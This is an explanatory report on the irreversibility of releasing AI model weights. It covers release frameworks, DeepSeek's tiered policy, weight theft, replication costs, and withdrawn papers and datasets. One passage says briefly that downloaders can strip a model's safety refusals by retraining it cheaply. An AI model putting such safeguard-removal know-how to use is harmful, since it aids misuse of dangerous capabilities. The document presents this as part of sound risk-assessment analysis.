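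Someone can treat release as final and still favour open weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that nobody can recall released weights, but they reject a simple choice between open and closed models. The discussion is several years old. Elizabeth Seger led a 2023 paper on the risks and benefits of highly capable open-weight models, and she co-wrote a 2026 paper with Casper and colleagues on the technical problems that remain.

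### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose 500 people hold a copy of a withdrawn model, and each has a 99% chance of never sharing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them shares it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. On average, five of them will share it. Even if each had a 99.9% chance of never sharing it, the chance that nobody shared the model would only be about 61%.

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because holders often respond to the same events. A legal threat may frighten most of them at once, and a hub can delete copies from hundreds of accounts in an afternoon. If all 500 always made the same choice, the chance that nobody shared the model would be 99% instead of 0.7%. Real groups probably fall somewhere between independent and identical choices, but nobody has measured where.

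Holders also differ in how likely they are to share the model. If 495 of them would never share it and the other five certainly would, the average chance that a holder keeps it private is still 99%, but someone will share it. The withdrawal itself may also prompt people to share. Some of the volunteers who re-uploaded Civitai's banned models might not have done so if the originals had stayed up.

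The calculation counts any sharing as a failure, whether someone gives a copy to one friend or uploads it to a popular hub. It therefore rules out plans that need every holder to cooperate, but not plans that aim only to discourage casual misusers.

### Deciding before the upload

A developer can turn a hosted model into an open-weight one later, but not the reverse, so waiting keeps both options open, though researchers and businesses go without the weights in the meantime. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, built their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* around this asymmetry. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because an open-weight model's developer cannot watch how people use it or block those who misuse it.

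Concordia AI and Z.ai sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model should have a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model should stay unreleased until the developer has reassessed it. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after its release, they say the response has to come from hosts, users and the rest of society rather than the developer.

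**Testing without the service's safeguards.** Tests of a hosted service can make the weights look safer than they are, because the operator's filters do not protect a downloaded copy. Turning off the filters solves only part of the problem, because a downloader can also retrain the model not to refuse requests. A thorough tester therefore trains the model further on harmful material and measures what it can then do.

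Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the developer had published the results of hostile retraining before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and the company released the model anyway. A test can inform such a decision, but someone still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

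Safeguards built into the weights offer limited protection. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have undone even the most resistant ones with several hundred steps of further training. Even if a safeguard survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to remove it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, because an attacker cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. But an attacker can still give the model a textbook or a scientific paper. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them once it was given the right text.

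Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, developers who wait for proof of safety will never publish a powerful model, so any who do publish one are relying partly on judgement.

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai did it with GLM-5.3, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the company co-wrote. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered broader access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

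The early stages of a staged release are reversible only if the testers use the model on the developer's servers. If twenty testers receive the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The last stage is as final as any other release, so staging helps only if the developer is prepared to stop before reaching it.

The developer can also keep the weights private and offer the model through a server. It can then repair or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but users don't get the independence that open weights would give them.

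Casper and colleagues examine some compromises. A developer can run part of the model on its own servers and give users the rest, so nobody outside has a complete working copy. However, the two parts must exchange data throughout each answer, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Releasing the weights in encrypted form is even less practical, because current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while a fairly small language model has billions.

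### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek became popular by publishing its models' weights. On 3 December 2026, a year after Hashim's complaint, the company stated when it might withhold them, in a summary of its systemic risk policy posted on its website. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), gives the fullest account.

DeepSeek begins by reaffirming its commitment to open weights. It then treats publishing weights and offering a model online as separate decisions, each with its own risk assessment. Approval for the website or for other companies' programs does not carry over to downloads, as Exame (2026) points out, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model whose weights it never publishes. The company says it will test every model it considers publishing without the service's safeguards, in four areas:

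- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out large-scale attacks on computer systems.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** whether it could drift from its intended goals and escape human control.

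DeepSeek assigns a level in each area separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). One dangerous skill can therefore subject a model to the strictest rules, even if its overall scores are unremarkable.

| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
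| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk and explicit approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record |

At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. To judge how close a model comes to one, the company looks at where people would run the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities that harm would require. It took this approach from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. At L3, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless this analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough below the red lines. Otherwise, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of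 the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

The L3 condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish. But Krueger's point applies here, because DeepSeek has to demonstrate a margin of safety with tests that are better at finding danger than at showing safety. The company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only begun, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin internally and the ethics committee that oversees the policy consists of at least seven people from the company's own departments, who may invite outside experts when they see a need.

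The published accounts also describe testing the model without the service's filters, but do not mention retraining it to remove its refusals. If DeepSeek does not test a retrained version, it will underestimate what a skilled downloader could do.

On 4 December, Guancha noticed that the document setting out DeepSeek's policy on irreversible releases had disappeared from the company's website. Its reporters worked from copies that social media users had saved, so the policy could still be read after it was removed. Guancha reported no explanation from DeepSeek. It remains unclear whether the company has restored the document or still intends to follow the policy.

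### Amodei's response to the open letter

The July 2026 open letter against restrictions on open models followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed the letter, and on 27 July he explained why in a statement that Anthropic published.

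Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. However, he thought powerful ones could be riskier than hosted models, partly because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce that risk, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

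His remedy is mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or hosted. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The tests would cover cyber and biological dangers and problems with the model's own behaviour. He also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, and action against companies that train their models on other companies' model outputs without permission.

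Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and increase competition. He did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted to settle such questions by testing each model.

Anthropic earns its money from hosted models, and Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of trying to hold back competitors. Amodei's proposed rule would apply to Anthropic too, but a company that finds a danger in its hosted model can add a filter and launch it, while an open-weight developer that finds the same danger may have to give up the release. This difference comes from how the two kinds of release work and would exist whoever proposed the rule,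 but it does give Anthropic a commercial reason to favor the rule.

### Rivals who release anyway

One developer's caution does not stop others from releasing dangerous models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If DeepSeek holds back a model and a competitor publishes an equally dangerous one a month later, DeepSeek loses customers and delays the danger to the public by only a month. Zhang notes that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages restraint by any single developer. Carelessness can also spread. Hashim worried that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing would strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners, on the grounds that dangerous models were going to exist anyway.

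DeepSeek's levels compare each model with what others have already released. This is sensible if the concern is marginal risk. But suppose a DeepSeek model is slightly better at hacking than any existing open-weight model, which puts it at L2. If a rival then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only a routine evaluation, even though its abilities haven't changed. If several developers adopted such rules, each release would loosen the conditions for the next, and the least cautious company would set the standard for all of them. Concordia AI and Z.ai recognise that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and advise developers to review their thresholds from time to time.

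Restraint has more effect when a developer is so far ahead that nobody else can publish an equivalent. It also has more effect when others join in. Alibaba and Tencent announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models shortly before DeepSeek published its policy, according to Guancha. This is some evidence that caution can spread too, though from a low starting point. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

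Amodei's mandatory tests would deal with the problem more directly, but only if they applied everywhere. He accepts that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part, and hopes it might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because an attack would threaten China too. Until such an agreement exists, a developer acting alone can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably cannot prevent it.

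### Stolen weights

A release policy also assumes that the developer will be the one to release the model. In autumn 2026, intruders gained access to unfinished models at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains open models for its customers.

Fireworks suffered two intrusions in October. It detected the first on 6 October, when someone used internal credentials to reach settings stored in a limited number of customer accounts. The company said then that it had found no evidence of access to models, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 24 October, intruders entered its development systems through a security failure at an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reports that, according to a company statement of 9 November, the information compromised in the second attack included model weights and datasets.

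Clubic reports that the intruders viewed the weights of some customers' unfinished models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, links the unfinished models to the first intrusion, so it is unclear which of the two intrusions exposed them. None of these accounts reports that anyone published the weights.

Fireworks believes the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to AI models, according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*. That would fit a wider pattern. At least 14 AI development platforms reported incidents between October and early November, according to the security company Wiz, cited by Infobae. In several cases the attackers sought access keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. Attackers used one stolen key to send about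 800,000 requests to an Amazon service in 30 hours.

The owner of that key ended the abuse by fixing the problem, which nobody can do once weights have been copied. The models at Fireworks were also unfinished, so their owners may not have tested them for dangerous abilities or trained them to refuse anything. A thief could have obtained a version that the developer would never have approved for release.

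The Fireworks case means that a developer who chooses server-only access has to protect the weights from the first day of training, including on suppliers' machines. It does not show that deciding before release is pointless. A thief may behave differently from the 500 holders in the earlier calculation, because someone who hopes to sell a model has a reason to keep it off public hubs, at least until the sale.

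### Using the time before a capability spreads

Better defences help whether a dangerous model comes from a cautious developer, a careless one or a thief. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that the time before a capability spreads should be used to prepare these defences. When a staged release ends in publication anyway, its main value may be the extra time it gives defenders. For example, the security partners who tried GLM-5.3 early could learn what it was capable of before everyone else could download it.

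Concordia AI and Z.ai make defences part of the decision to release. They compare the danger a model creates with a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm, so the same model may be acceptable in one year and not in another. Their examples of preparation include better cybersecurity, public education about misinformation, and mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop someone from buying the genetic material for a dangerous virus. They add that publishing weights can also help defenders, but lowers overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers' abilities.

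Whether defenses can improve fast enough depends on the threat. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models are about six months to a year behind the best closed ones. In that time, a software company with early access to a powerful model could use it to find and fix many of the vulnerabilities in its own software. Zhang cautions that defenders have to guard against every method of attack, while attackers need only one that works. He adds that early polling of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

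A delay of six months or a year would not be nearly enough to prepare for biological weapons. In the statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take several years even in the best case. Defenders would therefore have to start before any model had this ability, and developers would need much stronger reasons to publish the weights of a model that had it.

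## Rebuilding a withdrawn model from its published method

Even if every host deleted its copies of a withdrawn model, somebody could still train a similar one. Removing the weights achieves little if retraining is easy, but the difficulty varies enormously. In 2019, two master's students used about $50,000 worth of computing to rebuild a language model that its developer was withholding. GPT-4, released four years later, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train.

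A replica is a new model that can do about the same things as the original. It does not have the same weights, because training normally starts from random numbers. Even the developer would get different weights on a second attempt.

### What a reader learns from the paper

Replication has six requirements, and a typical paper provides some of them in full and others not at all.

| Requirement | What it involves | What a reader usually gets from the paper |
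|---|---|---|
| Idea | Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how | All of it |
| Architecture | The design of the network, such as its layers and how they connect | Most or all of it |
| Data | The material the model learns from | A description, but seldom the data |
| Settings | Choices such as how quickly the weights change during training | Some of them |
| Computing power | Chips, and the money to run them | None, though the paper may indicate how much to buy |
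| Skill | People who can work out why a training run is going badly | None |

The idea behind a model is the hardest part to take back. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching organisation fast.ai, suggested that showing what is possible is perhaps the most important step. Other researchers then know that the effort can succeed, which is one reason some people prefer to withhold a discovery altogether.

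Papers also contain less detail than they used to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Anyone trying to rebuild GPT-4 would have had to work out most of the method themselves.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, so it withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model.

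OpenAI withheld the large model rather than releasing and then withdrawing it, so no copies were circulating and outsiders who wanted it had to build it. This makes the case a cleaner test of replication. OpenAI expected some outsiders to succeed, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people more time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI had also explained where its data came from, so anyone could collect similar data. It had collected about eight million web pages by following links from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points from other users.

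Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 that spring. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. Leahy had to guess several details missing from OpenAI's paper, including how the learning rate changed during training and how OpenAI had joined the documents together.

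His model had the right size and nearly the right design, but it performed badly. *Addendum* compares its perplexity with GPT-2's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, his model scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, his model scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. Leahy thought his model might write worse than the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released. He believed the faults would be easy to fix, but he stopped work on the model and did not release it.

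Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better that August. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and kept most of its settings. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and they tried but failed to reach GPT-2's developers for details. Even so, their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. Google donated the computing power again, and the $50,000 is an estimate of what it would have cost.

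The difference between the two attempts shows how much the settings matter. Leahy had enough computing power and the same paper, but Gokaslan and Cohen started from settings that had already worked for someone else. If a developer leaves something out of a paper or later withdraws its code, a competitor's published code may supply what is missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-sized model. Gokaslan and Cohen published a full-sized replication later that month. Withholding the weights therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months, partly because groups that could have released one chose not to.

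OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without a release. By then, the withheld weights gave a capable group little that it could not get elsewhere.

### The falling cost of training GPT-2

Rebuilding GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now publishes teaching software. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train the model on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026, Karpathy spent about $73 to train a model on a single rented machine for 3.04 hours, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of language and knowledge.

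The cost fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years. To get the yearly rate, take the seventh root:

(43,000 / 73)^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

On average, then, each year's cost was about 40% of the previous year's. The fall was not perfectly steady. In 2024, Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The cost took five years to fall from $43,000 to $672, a factor of 64, and less than two more years to fall by another factor of nine.

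The documentation for Karpathy's program, *nanochat*, lists the improvements since then. By March 2026 the time was down to 2.02 hours and the cost to about $48. The latest improvement, switching to a better dataset, cut the time by more than a quarter.

These figures each cover a single successful training run and leave out failed attempts and the work of the people who found the improvements. However, someone repeating Karpathy's run does not have to pay for that work, because the whole procedure is in one file that anyone can download and run. The file provides the architecture, the settings and much of the skill needed, and the data is already public. Withdrawing GPT-2 today would therefore achieve almost nothing. It would also protect people from very little, since Karpathy compares talking to a model of this size to talking to a kindergartener.

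### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024, without releasing the code or the weights. Scientists could use it on a website, with a daily limit and only for non-commercial work. But the paper described the method in detail, step by step, and several groups began to rebuild the model.

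The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024 and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for common types of molecule. In September, the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely, and said it also reached AlphaFold 3's level. Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3's code earlier that month and made the weights available to academics on request.

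The developers made these comparisons themselves, and a model that matches another on average can do worse on the molecules a particular scientist cares about. Still, three groups reported similar accuracy within about six months of the paper.

Public data made AlphaFold 3 much easier to rebuild. The model was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have measured over several decades. Biological models can also be relatively cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. With the data and a detailed method available, a group mainly needed skill and a moderate budget.

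### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was harder to imitate because OpenAI published neither the training procedure nor the weights, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI did explain that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to reason at length before answering. It also showed that the model did better when it had more time to reason.

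DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months later, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The paper reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek had reached a similar ability with its own method, because there was no published one to follow, and its paper then made that method available to others.

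OpenAI's announcement had revealed only the idea, and a well-funded developer may need little more. DeepSeek may also have trained on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it had seen signs of this, though DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. If OpenAI was right, keeping the weights on its own servers did not fully protect what its models had learned.

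R1 is therefore evidence against trying to prevent replication by publishing a model's scores and keeping its method secret. Secrecy probably slows groups without much money or experience, but it did not hold back DeepSeek for long.

### How long a small group has to wait

Suppose a model costs C dollars to train today, and each year the cost of training an equally capable one falls by a factor of r. After t years the cost is C / r^t. A group with a budget of B dollars can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, so the waiting time in years is

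T = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that costs $50 million and a group with $500,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6. The table also shows the wait for a group with $50,000.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Wait with $500,000 | Wait with $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
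| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At r = 3, a budget ten times smaller adds about two years to the wait rather than making it ten times longer. The wait depends heavily on r, and researchers' estimates of r differ by more than a factor of ten.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured how much less computing a developer needed each year to reach a given level in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the paper the canonical work on the subject in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's Dario Amodei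 and a figure of about 3 from a study of falling prices among open models.

More recent work from the research institute Epoch AI points to a higher rate. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They gave each model an ability and each test a difficulty, so that a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Researchers can then compare how much computing it took to reach the same ability in different years. Ho and colleagues found faster improvement than earlier studies had, though they considered their results broadly consistent with those studies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor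 of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. The table uses 6, a middle value in that range.

MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is between 16 and 60. It includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. MIRI fitted a line through the models that, at release, had needed the least computing power for their level of ability.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Post-training improved quickly after 2023, so a study that leaves it out will find slower progress. MIRI's choice to include it is more relevant to replication, because someone rebuilding a model would use every improvement available.

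But MIRI's figure may also be too high. Newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests. Many spend extra computing on each answer, which does not count as training. Some learned from the answers of larger models, and their totals leave out the computing used for those larger models. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

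Epoch AI also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms, as it did in Karpathy's last step. People replicating a model can use a new algorithm as soon as somebody describes it, but a company can keep a good dataset to itself. If the best data stays private, latecomers' models will improve more slowly than the ones these studies measured.

Small groups may gain less for another reason. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training came from innovations that save more when more computing is used. The GPT-2 figures fit this finding. Karpathy's cost fell by a factor of only 2.5 a year, less than any rate in the table, even though the drop also reflects cheaper chips. At that rate, the group with $500,000 would wait five years.

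The rates in the table are for the amount of computing and leave out changes in its price. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 40% a year. Including this growth would shorten the wait at r = 3 from 4.2 years to about 3.2.

Cost also explains only part of the delay. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* looked at how long others took to match GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful, explicit replication whose weights outsiders could get was Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months. GPT-3 had cost at least $4.6 million in computing, which Meta could easily have paid in 2020, so the formula gives Meta a wait of zero. The actual delay must have come from other things, such as deciding to start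 and assembling a team.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance for the same money. Both effects help a small group, but they also help the company already ahead.

If training becomes three times as efficient, a group with $500,000 can train a model that would have cost $1.5 million before, and a leading developer with $50 million can train one that would have cost $150 million. The leader can still spend a hundred times as much as the small group. In practice the leader's advantage may grow, because leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret.

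Replication therefore threatens a withdrawn model's exclusivity sooner than it threatens the leader's position, because people who rebuild last year's model are still behind this year's. Pilz and colleagues think the leader's stronger model might help defend software, but that even a better model might not find a cure for something a weaker one had helped design.

The gap does close when performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. The same could happen with faked photographs. Once the pictures are good enough to deceive people, an old or rebuilt model does nearly as much harm as a better one.

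All of this assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. When a leading developer publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without waiting until they can train their own, so the group with $500,000 gets the $50 million model on the first day.

This also means that the group rarely has to wait until it can afford to train the model itself, because it can wait for another company to publish something similar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, and that the gap had shortened over time. Zhang gives a similar figure of six months to a year. Even at r = 60, the group with $500,000 would have to wait longer than that to afford its own training.

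For a general-purpose model, the next comparable release usually matters more than replication by a small group. Even if a host removes every copy of a withdrawn model that matched the best closed models, people will probably be able to download an equally capable one within a year. If the model was only average among open-weight models, they can do so already. But the lag is an average over many abilities. A model that was unusually good at one dangerous task might go unmatched at that task for longer, especially if other developers had filtered the subject out of their training data. The lag would also grow if developers who now publish their best weights stopped doing so, as DeepSeek's new policy allows.

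### When removing the weights still matters

Removing a model's weights is almost pointless when the method is public, the data is public, and the people we worry about can afford the training. GPT-2 now meets all three conditions. AlphaFold 3 would have met them for a well-equipped laboratory within months of the paper, though not for most individuals.

Most people who might misuse a model that costs $50 million to train could not afford to rebuild it, however clearly the paper explains the method. Removing the weights could keep the model from them for years if nobody published a substitute. It would do little to stop a government or a large company, which can pay today's price. Since few casual users can run the largest models anyway, removal matters most for models that are expensive to train but cheap to run, such as a small model trained with a great deal of computing.

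**Private data.** Suppose a hospital group trains a model on ten million patient records, publishes the weights and then withdraws them. A reader of its paper may know the architecture and every setting, but still cannot rebuild the model without the records. The waiting-time formula does not apply, because cheaper computing will not provide the records. Gokaslan and Cohen could work around OpenAI's missing dataset only because anyone could collect similar web pages.

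The hospital's model might also have memorised some of the records. If so, removing a copy of its weights protects those patients even if others can build an equally capable model, because a model trained on other data would not reveal their details. The same holds for a model that wrongs a particular person.

People who can download a model but not train one are the strongest reason to doubt the argument from replication. Downloading may take a few clicks, whereas Leahy needed 200 hours and still produced a poor model. When OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2, it found people discussing spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written any code for either. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes would-be misusers who showed little technical skill. They were not going to train a model, though they could perhaps have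 used a finished one.

This is true even when training costs very little. The formula gives a waiting time of zero for an image model of one real woman, yet many people who would download the finished model would not know how to make one or take the trouble to do so.

Removing a finished model stops people who can't train their own only until someone who can shares a replacement. Gokaslan and Cohen put the weights of their GPT-2 replication online, along with a page where visitors could generate text without installing anything. After that, people could use a model like GPT-2 without knowing how to train one.

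## Withdrawn papers, withdrawn datasets and withheld discoveries

To stop people from rebuilding a withdrawn model, its developer would have to withdraw the research as well as the weights. This is hard because scientists expect to be able to find any cited paper, even a discredited one, so archives and journals keep almost everything.

### What happens to a withdrawn paper

Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free online archive. Authors can withdraw a paper there, but they cannot delete it once the archive has announced it. The withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason and has no text to download, but anyone can still read the earlier versions in full. Journals that retract a paper also normally leave it online, with a notice and with its pages marked "retracted". They delete the text only in exceptional cases, such as a court order or a serious risk to health.

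A retraction warns people not to rely on a result. It cannot contain a method that is dangerous because it works, and the notice may even lead people to it. Retractions are not very good warnings either. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 722, about 5%, mentioned the retraction. Some authors probably worked from copies saved before the journal added the notice to its website.

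Papers are quick to save. DeepSeek's policy on irreversible releases stayed readable after it vanished from the company's website because people had saved copies. Prompt action can still do some good when the risky part is a long accompanying file, such as a program, that few people have downloaded, since readers can remember an idea but are unlikely to remember thousands of lines of code.

### Two withdrawn face and person datasets

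In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, which it had gathered from the web without asking them. Duke University's DukeMTMC dataset contained video of more than 2,000 people walking across the campus. Researchers used both datasets to build systems that recognise people. Microsoft and Duke took them down in 2019, after the artist and researcher Adam Harvey publicised their use by organisations that develop surveillance technology.

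In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection that its creators had not withdrawn. They checked which papers had used the data rather than just mentioning it, and traced new datasets made from the old ones. Papers published months after the withdrawals had used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC hundreds of times, directly or through these derivatives.

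Some of those projects must have begun before 2019, because research takes months to write up and review. Their authors may also have had the files already, so the count does not measure how easily a newcomer could get them. But Peng and colleagues found that both datasets were still available on file-sharing sites. Their count ends in 2021 at the latest, so it cannot show whether use has declined since.

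Derivatives make a dataset's withdrawal easy to miss. A researcher who downloads a cleaned-up selection of MS-Celeb-1M under another name may never learn that Microsoft withdrew the original. Microsoft also gave people little reason to stop using the data. It told the Financial Times that the employee who ran the website had since left, which sounds more like routine administration than a warning about privacy.

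In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), Luccioni, Corry and colleagues propose that whoever withdraws a dataset should explain why and set a timetable, and that a central repository should record the withdrawal. They also want conferences and journals to check whether new papers use withdrawn data. This could work well on academics, who need to publish, but not on a company building a private product, which never submits its work to a conference.

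### LAION-5B

The child abuse images that Thiel found through LAION-5B gave people a much stronger reason to stop using a dataset. LAION, a German nonprofit, had released LAION-5B in March 2022 as a list of links and captions, so anyone training a model on it had to download the images from the original websites.

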